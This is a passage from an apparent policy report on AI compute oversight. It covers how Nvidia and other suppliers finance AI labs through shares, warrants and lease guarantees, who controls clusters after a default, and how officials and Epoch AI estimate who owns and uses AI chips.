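Buying shares is the most direct method. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) describes a deal in which Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft buys Nvidia chips for Azure, so part of Nvidia's investment can return to it as revenue after passing through Anthropic and Microsoft. In exchange for its investment, Nvidia gets shares and any rights it negotiates in a shareholder agreement. Private companies seldom publish these agreements.

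In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) put its equity investments at $99 billion and its commitments to buy more at $25 billion. The report's note on private holdings gives a balance of $47.9 billion but doesn't break it down by company.

Nvidia's stake in OpenAI has changed since the companies first announced it. In September 2025 they signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia listed the ten-gigawatt partnership among its achievements that November. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia as part of a $110 billion funding round. The staged plan would have been more useful to an overseer than an ordinary share purchase, because each payment would have been evidence that OpenAI had deployed another gigawatt.

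AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, gave its customer a right to shares instead. In October 2025 it issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as its purchases grow from one gigawatt to six. The stages also depend on AMD's share price, which has to reach $600 for the last of them. The warrant works like a discount, because OpenAI receives almost free shares as it buys chips and can sell those shares to pay for more chips. Because AMD is a listed company, it had to file the terms with the SEC. These are the 2025 terms, so an official should check AMD's latest quarterly report for amendments and for the number of shares OpenAI has earned. A completed stage is good evidence of a delivery, but an incomplete stage is weak evidence that chips haven't arrived,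 since the share price may be what is holding it up.

In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia also received warrants for shares in listed companies. The warrants had a face amount of $4.8 billion, and Nvidia valued them at $824 million. The note doesn't name the companies.

A supplier that guarantees a lease pays nothing unless the tenant defaults, and the guarantee makes the landlord's lenders willing to accept a weaker tenant. Apart from the Ohio deal, Nvidia reported $3.5 billion of guarantees on data centre leases for neoclouds, which had set aside $712 million to cover part of the risk. The most Nvidia could have to pay falls as the neoclouds pay their rent. Nvidia did not name the neoclouds.

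*Nvidia's Next Move?* (Patrizio, 2026) describes the newest method, in which Nvidia promises to rent any GPUs that a neocloud's other customers leave idle and receives a share of revenue above the guaranteed level. Banks used to want a long contract with a large cloud company before they would finance the chips. Nvidia's promise allows a neocloud to borrow and still sell to start-ups that want contracts of only one to three years.

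These contracts matter more to an overseer than their size suggests, because they can make the supplier a user of the cluster's capacity. Suppose the neocloud in the example cluster finds customers for only 70 per cent of its 120,000 chips, and Nvidia has promised to pay $2 an hour for each of the rest.

36,000 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $631 million a year

36,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days

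The leftover capacity alone could support a training run above both legal thresholds in the first section. Nvidia trains its own models, such as Nemotron, and its commitments shrink both when it uses the capacity for research and when outside customers rent it. The neocloud can also take the capacity back whenever someone offers a better price. The user of those 36,000 chips could therefore change several times under the same contract.

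Nvidia reported $36 billion of such commitments in August, typically lasting six years, but did not break the total down by neocloud. The loan documents should contain more detail. Cape Fear Advisors found that in Indonesia, a $3.1 billion loan to a company called ZanKore had missed its October target for bringing in other lenders, and that Nvidia had yet to settle the terms of its contract for unsold capacity there.

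Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data centre leases, with terms of about fifteen years, which it expects to pass on to other companies. Until it does, a register of tenants would list Nvidia instead of the companies expected to use the buildings.

### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that SB Energy would build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first part will have 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, about 28 times as much as the example cluster. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) describes SB Energy as owned by SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, and reports that OpenAI invested in SB Energy earlier in the year. Nvidia is investing another $1.5 billion in the company. OpenAI will own part of its landlord,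 and Nvidia will own shares in both companies, supply the chips and guarantee the buildings.

*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes what happens if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price and, if it finds none, try to sell the building. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI must then repay. Construction will have nine phases, so the $105 billion cap, split evenly, would be about $11.7 billion per phase. If OpenAI defaulted on one phase with that full amount owed, and SB Energy found no tenant but sold the building for $8 billion, Nvidia would pay about $3.7 billion and OpenAI would owe Nvidia that sum.

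Nvidia's payment: $11.7 billion − $8 billion = $3.7 billion, which OpenAI then owes to Nvidia

Nvidia's right to repayment might be worth very little, because OpenAI would have just failed to pay its rent. The right would be worth more if OpenAI were otherwise solvent and had defaulted on one lease because of a dispute.

Dina summarises the arrangement as Nvidia backing the buildings and not the rent. That is right about the mechanism, because Nvidia does not pay SB Energy each time OpenAI misses a payment. But Nvidia's quarterly report describes the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments", and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* lists power and transmission costs among the items covered. The two descriptions are probably compatible. A data centre is worth what a tenant will pay for it, so the contract can guarantee the building's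 value and still calculate the shortfall from the payments OpenAI would have made.

None of the $105 billion is at risk yet. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. The amount at risk grows as SB Energy completes each phase, declines over the 20 years of each lease, and disappears if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the support depends on financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment being under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia's maximum exposure across all its guarantees was $118 billion on that date, and that it had paid nothing.

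In return for the guarantee, SB Energy's campus will host only Nvidia computing equipment, with limited exceptions. Webull, a brokerage, reports Nvidia's estimate that each generation of systems there could include about 1.5 million GPUs and generate $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 per cent in its latest quarter, which would mean a gross profit of $112 billion to $150 billion per generation. If the estimate refers to the first 4.25 gigawatts, one full generation of sales would earn Nvidia more than its maximum loss on the guarantee. If it refers to all eight gigawatts planned for the campus, the first 4.25 would earn a little over half as much, which is less than the maximum loss. Either way, the guarantee makes commercial sense as a cost of selling chips, provided OpenAI stays solvent long enough to buy them.

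The deal is unusually easy to trace. The State of AI notes that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended it in a LinkedIn post of about a thousand words without mentioning the amount, but an SEC filing disclosed the amount the same day. An official can learn the site, its owner, the tenant, the guarantor, the power capacity and the construction schedule from the public documents, two years before the first building opens. The guarantee does not cover the chips, so the official would have to trace their owner separately once somebody buys them.

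### The $500 billion platform

A week before the Ohio announcement, Nvidia said it had agreed with six investment firms to set up "financing platforms" for AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia teams up with financial giants to create $500 billion AI infrastructure* lists Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, and reports that the money would go only to data centres that use Nvidia equipment. The firms signed memorandums of understanding. In its results that month, Nvidia described the $500 billion as capital to be raised "over time, subject to definitive agreements", and it warned in its quarterly report that such agreements might never follow.

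An official can avoid most of the confusion by recording the status of each promise next to the amount.

| Nvidia's arrangement, August 2026 | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio guarantees | Up to $105 billion | Signed, each generally effective when its lease begins |
| Contracts for unsold capacity | $36 billion | Signed, shrinking as others rent the capacity |
| Leases to pass on to other companies | $20 billion | Signed, not yet begun |
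| Further share purchases | $25 billion | Committed, subject to conditions |
| Support for another 3.8 gigawatts in Ohio | Not stated | Nvidia's option |
| Financing platforms | More than $500 billion | Memorandums, using other investors' money |

Nvidia has promised none of the $500 billion. It may choose, project by project, to guarantee part of the equipment's later value. Cape Fear Advisors points out that four of the six firms belong to the group behind SpaceX's chip lease, but that the filings don't show whether that lease is the platform's first deal. Until filings make this clear, an official should record the lease under SpaceX and record no capacity for the platform, because the same chips could otherwise be counted twice.

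Large totals in the press need similar care because they can combine commitments to suppliers and customers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to both groups had reached $540 billion by November. Much of that is for Nvidia's own supplies, which accounted for $279 billion of its commitments three months earlier, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity.

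If the platform goes ahead, it could make tracing easier. Six firms would hold loan files on many operators' clusters, so a government with the power to request those files would need to ask only those six. The platform would also give Nvidia more influence over which companies can afford a cluster if the firms consult it on which projects to fund.

### When a shareholding amounts to control

The way a supplier accounts for a shareholding gives a rough first indication of its influence over the company. Under US rules, an investor with little influence mostly just records what the shares are worth. An investor with significant influence, which accountants usually presume from about 20 per cent of the votes, records its share of the company's profits and losses. An investor with control consolidates the company. Nvidia applied the second treatment to $3.3 billion of investments in "infrastructure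 financiers" and consolidated none of the vehicles among them. This gives officials a reason to look closer but doesn't prove influence, because the presumption starts at a much lower percentage for stakes in partnerships, a common form for investment funds.

For AI oversight, it is more useful to ask whether the shareholder could start or stop a workload, or replace the people who can. A passive shareholder can do neither, even with a $30 billion stake. It can vote at meetings and sell its shares.

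The percentage in a share register is a poor guide to an investor's board and veto rights, because even a small stake can carry any of them. These rights also differ in how much control they give. One seat on a board of nine gives the investor information and a single vote. A veto over new debt or the sale of the company lets the investor block a financing but not halt a training run. A veto over the annual budget comes closer to allowing that, because the lab then needs the investor's consent to pay for its compute. The right to appoint a majority of the board is control by almost any definition, since the majority can replace the chief executive.

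A supplier can also have power over a customer without owning any of it. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August, and when chips are scarce the supplier decides who gets them first. A lab that loses the supplier's favour may get its next cluster a year late. But the supplier cannot use delivery priority to stop workloads on chips the customer already has, so this influence extends only to future capacity. An official would look for it in delivery schedules, since the share register would show little of it.

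Step-in rights work the other way round, since they can give the guarantor power over present workloads, but only after a default.

### The day after a default

In the example cluster, the neocloud leases the chips from the SPV and sells the capacity to the AI lab. Suppose the chip supplier has guaranteed the neocloud's lease, with a right to take it over, and the neocloud misses a payment. The next day, the lab will almost certainly still decide what runs on the chips. Such leases normally require the SPV to give notice and allow the neocloud some time to pay, and the same engineers keep the machines running in the meantime. After that, who decides what runs on the chips depends on the contracts.

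| What happens next | Who can decide the workloads |
|---|---|
| The neocloud pays within the time allowed | The lab |
| The supplier takes over the lease and must honour the lab's contract | The lab |
| The supplier takes over the lease with no duty to the lab | The supplier, or a customer it chooses |
| The SPV ends the lease and its lenders sell the chips | The buyer, or a customer it chooses |
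| The neocloud enters bankruptcy | The lab at first, then whoever keeps the capacity under the court process |

The second and third rows differ only in whether someone promised the lab that its contract would survive a change of operator. Lawyers call this promise a non-disturbance agreement, and large tenants usually ask for one. A lab with a strong negotiating position will probably have one, but a start-up on a one-year contract may not. The lab's contract with the neocloud would not settle whether it survives, because the supplier and the lenders never signed it.

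If a neocloud files for bankruptcy in the United States, landlords and lenders generally cannot seize its property, including its rights under a lease, until a court allows it. A guarantor that expected to move in within days might wait for months. During that time, the neocloud would usually keep operating under the court's supervision, and it would have good reason to keep its largest customer.

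A supplier that does take over also needs people to run the cluster. It may have no staff on site, and its guarantee on the chips may not cover the neocloud's separate lease with the property developer. The supplier would most likely pay the neocloud's engineers, or another operator, to keep the cluster running. Contractual control could then pass to the supplier while the physical operation stayed the same, and an inspector visiting the site would not notice the change.

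If the lab stops paying, the neocloud can cut it off and offer the chips to others. If the neocloud also has a contract for the supplier to buy unsold capacity, the supplier could end up renting the chips the lab had used.

Broadcom and Google's support for Anthropic's capacity includes a right to take over a lease, but the Ohio deal, as Dina describes it, has SB Energy look for a new tenant or buyer while Nvidia pays the shortfall. Nvidia would still have some influence, because the campus would remain reserved for its equipment, which narrows the choice of tenants, and because it would be a shareholder in SB Energy. An official who wanted to know who might run 4.25 gigawatts after an OpenAI default should therefore ask SB Energy first.

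### Two readings of circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular because the supplier's money or credit comes back to it as sales. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) connects the Ohio guarantee with concerns that Nvidia is creating artificial demand for its chips. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) treats circular finance as one way that a crash could spread through the industry. Its precedent is the telecoms bust of around 2000, when equipment makers lent heavily to customers who bought their equipment and then went bankrupt. Matsuoka judges the probability of a crash scenario to be 25 per cent.

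The innocent reading is that this is supplier credit, which is common wherever equipment is expensive. Nvidia gives some highly rated customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders, and few people object. When the Ohio deal was criticized as circular, Huang replied, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." On this view, Nvidia is using its credit rating to support a customer with real demand but a short financial history, and it gets exclusivity in return for the risk.

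Revenue is circular in the simplest sense when a supplier buys shares in a customer and the customer spends that money on the supplier's products. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares and had revenue of $177.8 billion. If all the money it spent on shares had come back as sales in that period, it would have made up about 24% of revenue.

$42.4 billion ÷ $177.8 billion ≈ 24%

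If every company Nvidia invested in had spent all of that money on Nvidia chips within the same six months, that spending would have made up a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. The true share is probably lower, because Nvidia also buys shares in companies that are not customers. But the calculation leaves out guarantees and contracts for unsold capacity, which involve little cash themselves but let customers borrow far more.

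Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, calculates that neoclouds and AI labs bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in the quarter to October, and that their share of those sales fell from 45.3 to 44.1 per cent as Nvidia tightened its financing. Sales to this group still rose by about 18 per cent from the previous quarter. Tighter terms should have hurt demand that depended on Nvidia's support, so the rise slightly favours the view that demand did not depend on it. The evidence is weak because customers had probably arranged many of those purchases under the old terms, and Nvidia's category includes industrial companies and other enterprises that may never have needed its help.

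Better evidence would come from the tenants' revenue from customers. The supplier's support is temporary help if AI labs can pay their rent from that revenue, but it is sustaining the demand if they can pay only by raising more money from suppliers. Nvidia's payments under the contracts for unsold capacity will be a second indicator. They should stay small if outside customers want the chips and grow otherwise. The absence of guarantee payments so far is weak evidence, since the Ohio guarantees have not begun.

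Overseers have the narrower concern of whether they can rely on a supplier's account of its customers. A supplier learns more about a customer by helping to finance it. Nvidia sells many chips through intermediaries, but in the Ohio deal it knows the tenant, the site and the schedule. The same deal also gives Nvidia a reason not to report problems, because if a regulator shut down the customer as a result, Nvidia's shareholding could lose value, a guarantee could be triggered and Nvidia could lose future sales. Nvidia's vetting of Megaspeed, a foreign buyer of its chips, raises the same doubt about a supplier checking its own customer.

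A guarantor also has a reason to watch its customers closely, since it pays if they fail. This monitoring mostly helps detect financial trouble. It would not lead Nvidia to report a profitable lab that had trained a model above a legal threshold without telling anyone.

A regulator could test whether the conflict of interest distorts what suppliers report. It would take a sample of customers, some with the supplier's financial support and some without, and compare the supplier's statements about chip numbers, locations and users with delivery records and operators' logs. More errors or omissions for the supported customers would show that the financial tie affects reporting. If the error rates were similar, the regulator could use the supplier as one source among several, and a supplier with a financial stake in a customer might be better informed than one without.

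## Tracing rented capacity to its user

A chip supplier's records often list only the company that bought or leased the chips, and that company may rent them to somebody else. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, has a fairly short chain of companies between the site's owner and the compute's user. According to Epoch AI, the developer Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl, or both own the site, and Oracle reportedly buys all of the compute. Neither OpenAI nor the Stargate joint venture announced in January 2025 appears to own any of the site, so an official who searched a property register for either name would probably miss the campus.

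Other chains also include a reseller. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. If the neocloud also rents its building, the chain has four companies (the landlord, the neocloud, Microsoft and the customer), and each usually has contracts only with those directly next to it.

| Company | What it knows about the next company | What it usually can't see |
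|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The neocloud's name, its lease and the power it draws | The neocloud's customers |
| Neocloud | The reseller's name, the chips it has reserved and for how long | The reseller's customers |
| Cloud reseller | The AI lab's name, its bills and its chip use | The lab's code and data, or what it rents elsewhere |
| AI lab | The customers who use its models | Who holds title to the chips, or could take them over after a default |

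How much the neocloud can see also depends on who manages the machines. If the reseller rents whole servers and runs its own cloud software on them, the neocloud may learn little beyond how much power the servers use.

CoreWeave's filings show how hard it is for an outsider to trace rented chips to their user. An unnamed "Customer A" provided 72 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this customer is almost certainly Microsoft. But Microsoft might use the chips it rents from CoreWeave for its own models, for OpenAI or for any other cloud customer, so knowing who Customer A is doesn't establish who uses the chips.

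### SpaceX rents to its competitors

SpaceX runs the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres near Memphis, develops its own models through SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and began renting capacity to other AI companies in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. Elon Musk explained the deal by saying that SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2, according to Contrary Research's *SpaceX's Compounding Hardware Advantage*. The deal runs through May 2029, according to AI to ROI (2026). A registry of chip owners would not have shown that Colossus 1 had a new user, because SpaceX still owned it.

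Google agreed to rent about 110,000 SpaceX GPUs from October for $920 million a month, and the start-up Reflection AI has a deal for $150 million a month. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and the chips Google will rent each amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, out of a SpaceX fleet of about 1.4 million in mid-2026.

After renting out Colossus 1: 1.4 million − 0.28 million ≈ 1.1 million H100-equivalents

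After Google's rental begins: 1.1 million − 0.28 million ≈ 0.8 million

SpaceX's own lab probably has a different amount, because these sums leave out Reflection's chips, Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 and whatever SpaceX has installed since. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027.

Prices allow a rough guess at Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month covers everything it rents from SpaceX. If it pays the same rate as Google:

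$1,250 million ÷ $920 million × 280,000 ≈ 380,000 H100-equivalents

380,000 − 280,000 = 100,000 in Colossus 2

This estimate could easily be off by half. Colossus 1 contains mostly older chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) raises the possibility that Anthropic is paying a large premium. The contract's equipment schedule would settle it.

A rental contract in Google's name does not establish who uses the chips. Google could use them for its Gemini models or sell the capacity through Google Cloud, whose customers include Anthropic. SpaceX holds usage records on Anthropic, a direct competitor, so a regulator that relied on providers would be asking SpaceX to report on both a competitor and itself.

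### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government require providers to identify any customer that buys enough compute to train a frontier model. The rule the government proposed in 2024 was narrower and covered foreign customers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would record the customer's legal identity, directors, beneficial owners and stated purpose, and check them against government registers. It would then watch for usage that didn't fit the purpose, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. One suggested warning sign is an unclear source of capital. Egan and Heim also leave room to extend the scheme to companies that use their own chips, which would cover SpaceX's use of Colossus 2.

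The provider bills by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so it can measure a customer's compute without seeing the customer's data. At 40 per cent utilisation, the example cluster's chips would need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3,600 s × 0.40) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A lab using all 120,000 chips would reach the threshold in 24 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which would come after about 12 and 19 days. But the bill doesn't include the utilisation figure. A cautious provider could assume that the chips always ran at peak speed, and its count would then reach 10²⁶ after 28 million chip-hours, which the lab would use in less than ten days.

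The provider should know much earlier, because a customer that wants thousands of networked chips normally has to negotiate with a sales team. The provider can therefore complete its checks before the customer uses any chips. The warnings are mainly useful for customers whose orders grow over time. Egan and Heim expect few such customers, because most use either far less compute than a frontier lab or far more than the threshold.

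Chip-hours are a poor measure of a single training run because developers also run experiments and repeat failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times the compute of the training run. A customer billed for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model.

Providers also have to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Egan and Heim thought in 2023 that providers could not always do this, since both can keep a large cluster busy. They suggested starting with the type of cluster and the way its chips are networked, which the customer normally specifies when ordering. A year later, Heim and colleagues were more optimistic about telling the two apart. Some providers, however, sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data.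 Heim and colleagues hope that further research on this technology will let a customer prove a specific fact about a workload, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else.

They also distinguish keeping records from reporting them. A provider could keep most of its records private and hand them over only when the law required it, while reporting very large training runs as they happened. The records would help officials follow national trends in compute use, connect an account to a real company and work out what happened after an incident. In a rental chain, an investigator could trace the compute from the landlord through the neocloud and reseller to the lab, but only if each of them had kept its records.

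### Resellers and customers with several providers

When a neocloud rents to a reseller, its records list the reseller as the customer. If the reseller serves a thousand small companies, its total may cross a threshold even though none of its customers comes close. If it serves one lab with chips rented equally from three neoclouds, each neocloud sees only a third of what the lab uses. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate sublessors "where relevant". An investigation would almost certainly be relevant for a block of 100,000 chips.

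Even without resellers, no single provider sees everything a leading lab uses. OpenAI mainly rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has also signed deals with Amazon and Google. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave. Labs split their compute across providers for ordinary reasons, such as shortages and price, but a developer could also do it to avoid attention. For instance, a lab could rent 30,000 of the example chips from each of four providers for 60 days.

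30,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 5,184,000 s ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each provider

4 × 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total

Each provider would reach the 50 per cent warning but not the threshold. The lab would struggle to spread one training run across four sites, because the chips need fast connections to each other. It could more easily train a model in stages, moving it from one provider to the next.

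Banks have dealt with the same problem. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their deposits across accounts and days. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers share information to catch customers who split their compute use in a similar way, but competitors that exchange customer data may break antitrust law. They recommend official guidance on what providers may share, and the use of private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the others.

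Matching names will not catch a lab that opens each account through a different shell company, so the lists have to include beneficial owners. Providers could also send their records to a regulator that adds them up itself. This would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because no provider would see another's customers.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Epoch AI's datasets are a good test of how much outsiders can learn from public evidence. To estimate chip ownership, Epoch AI first works out how many chips of each type have been sold, mainly from vendors' revenue and reported prices, and converts them into H100-equivalents.

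It then divides Nvidia's sales among buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, but it doesn't give each company's share. Financial analysts estimate those shares. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, which Epoch AI converts to about 21 per cent of data centre revenue.

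The analysts' shares don't quite match what Nvidia has said. The analysts put Microsoft, Amazon and Google at about 37 per cent combined in 2024, whereas Nvidia put those three and Oracle at around 50 per cent for much of 2025. Epoch AI therefore raised Amazon's and Google's shares slightly and estimated Oracle's at 7 to 8 per cent. It also raised Meta's share from 11 to 13 per cent, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending had fallen during a year of rapid AI construction.

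Large buyers get more chips for their money, so their share of revenue understates their share of chips. If they account for half of sales and get a 10 per cent discount, the correction is about 6 per cent.

(1 − 0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 1.06

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws a plausible value for each one and calculates the result. As Epoch AI explains for its companion estimates of use, the published figure is the median result, and the 90 per cent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

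CoreWeave publishes enough for Epoch AI to use a different method. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity.

290 MW ÷ 197,000 ≈ 1,472 watts per GPU

That is about what an H100 needs once its share of the server and other equipment is included. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity but not its number of GPUs, so Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. On that assumption, CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, with an interval of 758,000 to 805,000. The interval is probably too narrow, because the simulation doesn't allow for CoreWeave having bought an unusual mix of chips. As a check, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave's GPUs would have earned about $4.9 billion during 2025, allowing for the new ones starting work gradually through the year. CoreWeave's actual revenue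 was $5.1 billion.

Across all chips, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That was still its latest figure at the end of November 2026.

Epoch AI has published other shares for the same five companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives "over 70%", while Epoch AI's newsletter gives about two-thirds, up from around 60 per cent. The newsletter's figures are probably loosely rounded, since both are a few points below the more exact ones. The difference is also small compared with the uncertainty in the data. The interval for Google's TPUs alone is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents wide, or 7 per cent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. A separate figure of around 60 per cent covers only Nvidia chips. The five companies' share of all chips is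 larger because Google and Amazon kept nearly all of the chips they designed.

### How Epoch AI estimates who uses the chips

Epoch AI released a second dataset in September 2026 that estimates the compute available to five leading AI developers, regardless of who owns it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the estimates for December 2025, the latest date in the series.

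| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A power estimate in an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
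| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company filings and analysis of its data centres |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the time. The rest of the 20 million sold were probably in transit, in storage or awaiting installation.

OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI meant the power for computing equipment and a 10 per cent chance that it meant the whole facility, including cooling. To convert the power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling shortly before. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which agrees well with the power-based estimate.

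The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it relies partly on a competitor's claim. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Google and Amazon chips. Data centre analysis gives some support to OpenAI's claim. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to be for Anthropic, alone held 470,000 H100-equivalents.

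For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with all the chips Google owns, removes those not yet running and estimates the lab's share.

4.98 million × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The figure of 0.46 for DeepMind's share of Google's AI compute is mostly judgement. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other. Estimating the share used by Meta's lab requires a similar guess, because Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

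For SpaceXAI, the documentation gives 635,000 instead of 615,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. This estimate includes a one-in-three chance that some chips in the second group at Colossus 2 were running by the end of December. SpaceXAI probably ranks fifth on either figure.

The intervals suggest that a lab that rents all its chips is easier to measure than one whose parent owns them. The top of OpenAI's interval is 1.7 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta's lab. Renting from another company produces bills, contracts and statements to investors, some of which become public. Google can move chips from advertising to DeepMind without informing any outside company.

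Some of the uncertainty is about what counts as use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI includes that compute because Anthropic pays for it. It tries to exclude the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for it. Epoch AI thinks the choice could change either lab's estimate by 10 to 25 per cent. A regulator concerned with training might exclude both, because a lab may be unable to move that compute to research.

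OpenAI's median is higher than DeepMind's, but the intervals overlap so much that either company could have had more. Overlap is less informative when two companies' estimates depend on the same uncertain number. For example, if Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, its figures for Microsoft and Meta are both too high, but Microsoft still owns more Nvidia chips than Meta.

### Counting the same cluster four times

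Rental chains can also cause the same chips to be counted more than once. *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets* (Bajarin, 2026) follows an example cluster through four companies' announcements. The manufacturer reports a sale of servers, the neocloud reports the equipment it owns, a large cloud company reports its commitment to rent the capacity, and the AI lab announces the same capacity in gigawatts. All four announcements can be accurate, but adding them up would give 480,000 chips for a cluster that has only 120,000.

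Bajarin's solution is to count hardware only under its owner and to list who uses it in a separate table, without adding the two tables together. In the SpaceX case, all 1.4 million H100-equivalents would go under SpaceX in the table of owners, and Colossus 1 would go under Anthropic in the table of users.

This works only if everyone agrees on who the owner is, and SPVs make agreement harder. Epoch AI credited all TPUs to Google through 2025 but planned to review that attribution, because it expected Anthropic to buy about 600,000 of the newest type in 2026.

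600,000 × 2.3 ≈ 1.4 million H100-equivalents

That is more than Epoch AI's median for all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. We know from the financing documents that an SPV is buying TPUs for Anthropic's use. One analyst might list them under Google, another under Anthropic and a third under the SPV's investors, and a government that merged the three lists would count each TPU three times.

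Counting planned chips alongside working ones causes larger errors. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts chips by owner or operator, leaves out tenants, and labels each cluster as deployed, installing or announced. For Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, it lists 100,128 GPUs deployed by July 2026, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million announced, so less than 5 per cent of the total was running.

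The index also lists 26 gigawatts of contracted compute for OpenAI, nearly 14 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Ten of those gigawatts are Nvidia systems, the same amount as in the two companies' letter of intent from September 2025, so they may not be under a binding contract. Chip deals and cloud deals can also overlap. If OpenAI uses AMD chips in an Oracle data centre, the same gigawatt could appear in its agreements with both companies.

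### Which questions need company records

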